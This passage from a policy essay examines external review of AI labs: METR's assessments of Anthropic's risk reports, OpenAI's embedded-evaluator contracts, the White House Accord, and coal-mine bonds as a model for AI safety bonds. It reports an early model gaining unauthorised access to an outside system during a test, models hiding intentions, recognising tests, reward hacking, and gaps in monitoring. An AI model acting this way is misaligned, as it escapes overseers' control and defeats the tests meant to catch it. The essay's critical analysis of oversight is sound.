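Anthropic is less sure of some of these than of others. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against a model whose misalignment is both pervasive and unknown. It also lists ways the whole assessment could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their abilities may jump suddenly as they grow. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but Claude is not an independent reviewer.

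### Why METR agreed, and why that isn't very reassuring

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, which is roughly the first of the four reasons for calm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

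This matters a lot in practice because good safeguards and good training might carry over to the next model, but Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026, three months before METR published it, and is weak evidence about any that are much more capable.

The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. This may be the most damaging criticism in the review. If a company would have called the risk low even if it were moderate, outsiders learn almost nothing from its verdict, however honestly the company reached it.

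Finally, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Some of that monitoring blocks dangerous actions as they happen, but much of it is software that reviews records of what the models have already done. Reviewing records can catch a model that misbehaves repeatedly, but it is much less useful against a single irreversible act.

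METR couldn't describe the examples, so outsiders can't judge how bad they were. But the examples changed the opinion of reviewers who knew the subject well, which suggests the public version lacked something important. METR still agreed with the overall rating, so it is arguable whether this omission made the public version "significantly redacted".

### What a reader of the public version would have missed

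The headings in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* mention several lapses that Anthropic disclosed. It had let the grading process in training influence the reasoning its models write down, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. In one instance, it had left agents unmonitored and unrestricted while they had access to sensitive resources.

A careful reader could therefore have worked out that Anthropic's safeguards were imperfect, but could not have known that outside experts considered them a minor part of the case for low risk, or that unpublished examples made the monitoring look worse.

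The gap between the public and private versions is easier to see in the section on automated research, because part of it is numerical. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

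Nothing in the public sentence was false, but Anthropic gave the public the more comfortable of two answers that the estimate could easily have supported. A doubled pace of progress is part of the threshold for compulsory review, and the estimate was very close to two, with a lot of uncertainty. Only readers of the private version could see how close and uncertain it was.

### How METR's opinion has changed

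METR's earlier reviews concerned the same sort of risks in less capable models.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Level of risk | METR's view of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, test data, staff interviews | Agreed it was very low | Strong enough to support the conclusion |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
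| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Some non-public material | Agreed it was very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Internal report only | Agreed it was low | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, the models of July 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Agreed it was low | Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold |

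The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic said it wrote as practice for obligations it might face later. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it had Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions the reviewers were relying on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might reason its way to bad behaviour almost by instinct, without writing down anything suspicious, though METR thought this unlikely. It also found the redactions reasonable.

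By the following March, the objections had become more serious. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might have recognised that many of the test scenarios were artificial. Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't do much on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

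An incident had in fact occurred before the release, although neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. METR had written in March that some low-severity misbehaviour it knew of suggested there might be more that nobody had detected, and the incident shows that this suspicion was justified. It also shows that an outside reviewer who depends on the company for information can't correct for what the company hasn't found.

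In May, METR (2026) came closest to rejecting one of Anthropic's conclusions. From the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey and counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

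METR has agreed with Anthropic five times in a row, which might raise doubts about whether it would ever disagree. But the models could not yet do very much, so their risk probably was low, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have written that the evidence was inadequate. METR's independence won't really be tested until it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic doesn't.

### Did the reviews change anything?

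METR's reviews changed Anthropic's documents. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version listed nine minor and three significant, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report for a similar reason, and in May it again expected Anthropic to revise what it had published.

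This work is useful, but a report that incorporates its reviewer's corrections reads better than the reasoning the company originally relied on. METR handled this sensibly in May by publishing its reviews of both versions and recommending that people read the first.

Having to share evidence with METR also led Anthropic to find the January incident, more or less by accident and before METR had expressed any opinion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and disclosed three cases in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the January incident, the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

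METR may also have influenced Anthropic's declaration about automated research. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, and five days later Anthropic declared that it had. The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic may have had newer data or already been planning the announcement. Still, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep denying that it had crossed the threshold when its own reviewer had just called this plausible.

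None of this is known to have stopped or delayed a release, and the timing made that unlikely. METR's October review came out 67 days after the Risk Report, and its November review 83 days after, and the models were in use the whole time. Anthropic didn't break its 30-day rule, because those reviews weren't compulsory.

Anthropic's known response to the October review is fairly mild. It commented on the draft, and METR made small wording changes without altering its conclusions. After engaging these reviewers, Anthropic had announced that independent evaluators would get deeper access. METR expects different terms for its future work.

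### How independent is METR?

Money is probably the smallest problem. METR raises funds from donors, and in 2026 it announced new funding for work including risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Anthropic's policy also bars a reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

Access is harder to replace. METR can test public models without permission, but it can't review a confidential report that a company declines to share. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks inside OpenAI that summer testing its monitoring. Developers would offer such invitations less often if METR had a reputation for ambushing its hosts. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely"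 on AI companies continuing to work with them, but very few people are that dependent.

However, Anthropic also depends on METR. It has used METR repeatedly, so switching to a gentler reviewer straight after a harsh review would attract attention. METR's position is therefore safer than that of a reviewer on its first job, though nothing guarantees that Anthropic will use it again.

The rule on personal ties covers family members, romantic partners and people who share a home, but not friends, former colleagues or reviewers who hope to work at Anthropic. In a field this small, stricter rules might exclude every qualified reviewer. METR grew out of the research centre of Paul Christiano, who is now a member of OpenAI's safety committee. Even when a review is honest, ties like these make the reviewer and the company more likely to overlook the same problems.

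Confidentiality is the most serious weakness. Anthropic could redact any part of the October review or veto its publication. These terms were stricter than Anthropic's own policy for formal reviews, which lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions, so the veto does little to weaken the published review. But it would have mattered a great deal if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

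The terms in November were better in one way, because METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

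That explanation is plausible, and there is even a safety argument for it. It also shows how race pressure affects a review that doesn't delay a launch. Anthropic has no need to cancel or hurry such a review, but the closer its rivals are, the more of the evidence counts as a competitive secret, and the more the public has to take the reviewer's word in place of the company's.

Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can form their own views. Otherwise, she argued, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepted that companies would need to redact some intellectual property. In November, METR could share its main conclusions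 about risk freely, but much of the evidence behind them had multiple plausible interpretations, and other experts who might have read it differently couldn't see it.

METR also has no power to block anything. If it had written in October that the risk was unacceptable, Anthropic could have kept using and selling the same models, with some damage to its reputation. The extent of that damage depends on how much of a review people remember. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, fairly summarized the October review in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that risk was low, but a company's customers will mostly remember that risk was low.

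Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers a model past the automated research threshold and is as heavily redacted as METR's November assessment, it will be the first report for which the policy requires outside review. Anthropic could make that review much more convincing by naming the reviewer now and giving up its veto before anyone knows the result.

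## Evaluators placed inside the company: OpenAI's promise and its contracts

METR based its October review of Anthropic on a report that Anthropic had prepared. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to its systems or staff, can look for evidence the company left out or never noticed. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such assessors in. By mid-November OpenAI had reached agreements with four organisations, so anyone can now compare those agreements with its chief executive's promise.

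### Two pledges in September

As part of his call for the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei pledged that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Sam Altman matched the pledge on September 12, vowing on X that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

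The details of the Hugging Face attack had just alarmed the public, and OpenAI would have looked bad if it had ignored Anthropic's offer. Posting the promise required almost nothing of OpenAI. Competition between the two companies therefore helped produce the pledge, but it did much less to make OpenAI keep its word, because the terms came two months later and out of public view.

"Employee-like" is vague, but it has some meaning, because safety employees can usually read colleagues' messages, ask them questions and follow a lead from one project to another without getting permission each time.

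### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, when training was over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons for wanting to be inside:

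- A dangerous model may do its worst while only the company is using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.
- Models may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

OpenAI had already let two outside evaluators examine the attack after it happened. One of them, METR, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Such an investigation helps people understand an accident, but an assessor working inside the company in June might have seen the warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed, and might have disagreed with their advice that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

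### The conditions researchers asked for

On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, published an open letter on how the arrangement should work. Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes it, they wanted evaluators to have:

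- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- unhampered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish their results
- protection from retaliation
- colleagues from other organisations, with different specialities and points of view, in each company.

The coalition includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage. METR later made agreements with both companies, so some of the people setting the conditions hoped to do the assessments themselves. The conditions are still sensible, because an assessor who must please the company to keep working there isn't much better than an employee and may know less.

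On September 30, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) went into more detail. It proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. None of the letter's conditions, as reported, would let an assessor stop a model.

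### Four organisations, four jobs

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a different task.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined contract. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment, or the controls on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are worth testing because any of them could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish one report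 on training and another on everything else.

METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can sample versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what they did, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring, following an exercise earlier in the year.

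Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model earns a good score by cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents laying out the case that the models are safe. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. The two plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

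Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but of the four it gives outsiders the least reason to believe OpenAI's claims about them.

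### Talking to the staff

Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

This rule does the most harm when an employee has something awkward to say. Suppose an engineer outside the approved group thinks a monitor has been missing dangerous behaviour. Many people in that position would keep quiet, because to tell Apollo they would have to let the company know about the conversation, weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

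Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The confirmation rule helps because an informal remark may be mistaken, whereas OpenAI is answerable for any remark it formally confirms. A false confirmation about catastrophic risk could violate California's SB 53. Readers could also learn something from a refusal to confirm, unless OpenAI refuses routinely. But the rule applies only after a conversation has taken place, and the approved list may prevent the most useful conversations.

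### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how the removals affected their conclusions. This protects readers, who can give a conclusion less weight if they know that evidence is missing.

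Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found a similar model misbehaving in January, the public would not learn of it from the report.

Transluce will give OpenAI's board safety committee its complete findings, without redactions. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement. The committee's part-time directors have depended on executives for information, and now they will hear from people who have seen some of the evidence and don't work for those executives. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it can't settle a dispute about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI or the company's executives.

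OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the work starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable, but a company could use it to keep out a harsh critic. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company. A long cooling-off period would help a lot, because evaluators often go on to work for frontier developers.

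| Subject | The pledge or the open letter | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The access an employee or internal assessor has | Selected models, records and training runs. Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
| Conversations with staff | Implied by "employee-like" | Apollo may speak freely only to approved staff |
| Internal messages | Implied by "employee-like" | No assessor has access to Slack, according to a critic |
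| The board | Unhampered access | Transluce can appeal to the safety committee and will give it a full report |
| Publication | Freedom to publish | Redactions for confidentiality, and nothing from Transluce about internal-only models |
| Range of evaluators | Several, with different specialities | Four, with different tasks |

OpenAI did well on the range of evaluators and fairly well on access to the board. It fell short on access to systems, staff and messages, which Altman's phrase covered most directly.

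### Did OpenAI break its promise?

On November 13, before OpenAI had announced the programme, Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce was about to start work inside OpenAI and had good reason to be polite about the company, so its statement is stronger evidence than a complaint from a rival or a former employee.

Outside critics agreed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx also pointed out that none of them had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what staff say to one another. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's post "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a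 grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows better than most people what its employees can see.

Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought the agreements plainly didn't meet Altman's commitment. He found it telling that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, without mentioning the September pledge.

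OpenAI defends this as a first phase. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is probably true. Outsiders have rarely been able to examine a developer's unreleased models, training records and unedited reasoning, and a company that has just had a serious security incident should be careful about who gets access to them.

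Security explains some of the restrictions better than others. OpenAI has good reason to make assessors work on its own devices and to remove technical secrets from their reports. It is less clear how OpenAI protects those secrets by stopping an unapproved employee from privately describing a worry about a test. OpenAI may fear that assessors will remember confidential information after they leave, but it already took that risk when it let them read source code.

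The claim about standards is only partly right. There is no agreed full set of standards, but the AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. OpenAI also had the September letter and Apollo's principles to work from.

I think OpenAI has kept a smaller promise than the one Altman made. A first phase can lead to employee-like access, and a broader assessment by Transluce would be a step towards it. But OpenAI hasn't set a date for providing that access, so it can stay in the first phase for as long as it likes.

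### The White House Accord

On September 29, between Altman's pledge and the contracts, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The six companies that signed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The commitments are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny as the layers of oversight, and adds that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

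In the Accord, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is much less than Altman had offered. A company could fulfill the pledge by hiring a reputable firm to inspect one system for a week. OpenAI's four agreements probably meet the Accord, and go well beyond the minimum it requires.

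Unlike a personal pledge, the Accord is a promise made by six competitors, so none of them gives its rivals a large advantage by keeping it. But terms that all six will accept are likely to suit the least willing of them. OpenAI therefore judged itself by the easier of its two promises when it cited the Accord.

The promises became a little firmer in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed that by December 31 they would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company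 could hire an auditor on time and still release two or three models before receiving the audit.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic moved faster, announcing on October 15, about a month after the pledges, that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

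METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much closer to the September pledge than OpenAI's are. They also weaken OpenAI's argument that security requires an approved list of staff, since Anthropic has similar secrets and also fears losing them. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

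Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and their regulator can order the bank to change.

The first results were also less open than the October terms suggested. METR says Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, which was heavily redacted. That right is far broader than the narrow categories announced three weeks earlier. METR may have agreed to it before the new arrangement began, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its word. The next report should show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories when a finding involves information its rivals would want.

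Access alone also doesn't make an assessment trustworthy. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outsiders can't repeat a test if the company has removed the evidence.

### "One part of one model's training"

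The first news from the OpenAI pilots was about the evaluators' access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo thought OpenAI had narrowed the work so much that Apollo might be unable to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

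Apollo knew the terms were limited when it accepted them, and OpenAI may just be enforcing them. But Apollo's announced task was to assess models throughout training, testing and internal use. An evaluator who sees only part of one training run can't judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use.

Narrow access can make a clean report almost worthless, even if every word in it is true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that assessors never report a fault that isn't there. If assessors with wide access would find a real fault 70% of the time, a clean report from them lowers the chance of a fault to about 7%. If assessors with narrow access would find it only 10% of the time, their clean report lowers the chance to about 18%, but a customer who read only the headline couldn't tell the two reports apart.

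This is why Apollo's right to explain its limits in public matters. It let outsiders hear about the problem within three weeks. Otherwise, they might have waited months for a thin report and taken it as good news. Apollo also has some experience of publishing awkward results about OpenAI. The two previously worked together on research showing that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions.

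If Apollo can appeal to OpenAI's safety committee on the same terms as Transluce, the dispute is a good early test of the committee. The directors could order OpenAI to widen Apollo's access long before the pilot ends in March, and doing so wouldn't require delaying a launch.

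## Money and reputation at stake: mine-cleanup bonds and proposals for AI

Apollo's complaint about its narrow access embarrassed OpenAI but cost it no money. With a bond, a company sets money aside, or pays a third party to guarantee it, and forfeits the money if its claim turns out to be false. Posting a bond barely delays a launch, so it ought to appeal to companies with rivals close behind. No AI developer is known to have backed a safety attestation with one. American coal companies have had to post bonds since 1977, but for years some of the largest met the requirement with bonds that had no money behind them.

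### How big a bond must be

Suppose a developer will gain $200 million if customers and regulators believe that its model passed certain tests. If the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that somebody exposes it. If the claim is true, there is still a 1% chance that whoever judges the matter gets it wrong. Call these probabilities *p* and *q*, and call the bond *B*. An honest developer will post the bond and a dishonest one won't, as long as

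*qB* < gain < *pB*

A bond between $1 billion and $20 billion would deter the dishonest developer, which expects to lose a fifth of it, without deterring the honest one, which expects to lose a hundredth. With a $5 billion bond, the honest developer expects to lose $50 million and come out $150 million ahead, while the dishonest one expects to lose $1 billion, more than it would gain, and so doesn't take part.

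If a rival gets close and the gain from lying rises to $2 billion, the minimum bond rises to $10 billion. The $5 billion bond no longer deters lying, because a liar now expects to gain twice what it loses. A bond between $10 billion and $20 billion works both before and after the rival gets close, so it makes sense to set the bond in that range from the start.

| Situation | Gain | *p* | *q* | Bonds that work |
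|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $200 million | 20% | 1% | $1 billion to $20 billion |
| Close rival | $2 billion | 20% | 1% | $10 billion to $200 billion |
| Close rival, more lies exposed | $2 billion | 50% | 1% | $4 billion to $200 billion |
| Close rival, careless judge | $2 billion | 20% | 10% | $10 billion to $20 billion |
| Close rival, judge who can't tell true from false | $2 billion | 20% | 20% | None |

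Tying up money is also expensive. If tying up the bond for a year costs 5% of its value, an honest developer expects to pay 6% of the bond in total and a dishonest one 25%. During the race, the bond then has to be between $8 billion and about $33 billion, a much narrower range.

A company can avoid tying up cash by paying another firm, called a surety, to guarantee the bond. If the surety has to pay, it can normally recover the money from the company, so a solvent company still bears the loss. The surety loses money only if the company can't repay it, so it has good reason to examine the company carefully before guaranteeing the bond.

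### Cleaning up after coal

Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal company must restore the land it digs up, usually by returning it to roughly its old shape and replanting it. Before mining, the company must give the regulator a bond large enough to pay for the restoration if the company fails to do it. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted about $10.2 billion of these bonds in 2017. Sureties guaranteed 76% of the total.

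A promise to restore land is much easier to bond than a claim about an AI model. An unfilled pit is hard to hide, so *p* is close to one, and a company that walks away saves roughly the cost of the cleanup. A bond equal to that cost is therefore about enough.

Even so, bonds have often failed to cover the cost of cleanup. Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds. The money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators hadn't yet determined whether it was enough in the rest. One reason for shortfalls is unexpected water pollution. Regulators can't legally approve a mine that they expect to pollute water in the long term, so the original bond never includes the cost of treating such pollution. A bond for an AI model could have the same gap if its size depended on the developer's own finding that the worst outcomes wouldn't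 happen.

### Bonds with no money in them

The 1977 law also lets states accept a "self-bond", in which the company just promises to pay. A company could qualify with an "A" credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds couldn't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country. When federal officials approved these rules in 1983, they thought some coal companies were unlikely to go bankrupt.

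Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest US coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy. Insurance Journal (2016) put their combined self-bonds at $2.2 billion, while GAO puts them at about $2 billion. Falling demand from China and cheaper natural gas had hurt all three companies at once.

Regulators had trouble acting even when they saw the danger. In 2015, Wyoming found that Alpha had stopped meeting the requirements for self-bonds and ordered the company to back $411 million of cleanup promises with some other kind of bond. Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming let the company keep mining because it thought a working mine was more likely to pay for its cleanup than a closed one. In return for not enforcing the order, the state got a claim that would rank ahead of other creditors if the company was liquidated. It made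 similar deals with the other two, according to figures published by Columbia University.

| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Amount promised to the state during bankruptcy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |

(The figure for Alpha's promise is GAO's. Columbia's is $67 million.)

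Wyoming never had to try to collect even that much, because all three companies reorganised and survived. WORC, which campaigned against self-bonding, reports in *Coal Bankruptcy* that federal judges ordered the companies to replace their self-bonds. Alpha did so about 17 months after Wyoming's order. Peabody shed $5 billion of debt and provided $1.26 billion in surety bonds, according to the Casper Star Tribune's *Peabody emerges from bankruptcy, cuts $5 billion in debt* (2017). A liquidation could have left states with worthless self-bonds and enormous mine pits to fill.

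Arch at first resisted replacing its self-bonds, arguing that real guarantees would use up cash it badly needed, but it then replaced them and kept its mines open. A weak company can sign a self-bond as easily as a strong one, but it will have trouble persuading a surety to back it. A company may therefore be right that a real bond is too expensive for it, and that may be a good reason to want one.

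An AI developer that promises to pay for any harm its model causes, but sets nothing aside to do so, has offered a self-bond. The value of that promise depends partly on which company makes it. In February 2015, federal officials conceded that Peabody and Arch might not qualify for self-bonding, but said that their subsidiaries did, and the law allowed the subsidiaries to self-bond. Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy within a year. OpenAI's legal framework also assigns responsibility to particular companies within the group, so anyone accepting a guarantee from one of them should ask what that company owns.

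Attempts to reform coal self-bonding have also been discouraging. In August 2016, the federal mining regulator advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but it withdrew the advice the following year. In 2018, GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding for coal. Federal rules had banned self-bonds for mining metals such as gold and copper in 2001, also after bankruptcies.

### A company can't lose more than it owns

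Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why the threat of paying damages is too weak when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and will take precautions as though that were the whole harm. In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who can't pay for the full harm takes less care than that, and one who is poor enough takes none.

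Rich companies have this problem too if the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could spend $8 billion to reduce the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The public's expected loss would fall by $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss would fall by only $5 billion, so it would have no financial reason to spend the money.

Shavell also shows that such a company has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. Governments can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, Shavell (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them, and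 to weaken precautions when they can't.

The worst catastrophes could leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them, so a payment due only after such an event would not deter anyone.

Both difficulties are much smaller if the developer forfeits the bond for making a false statement, whether or not any harm follows. The bond then has to outweigh only what the developer gains by lying. In the race example, that required $10 billion, which is only 2% of the value of a $500 billion company. Such a bond could make the developer more truthful about its tests while there was still time to act on them, though it couldn't compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

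### Somebody has to decide

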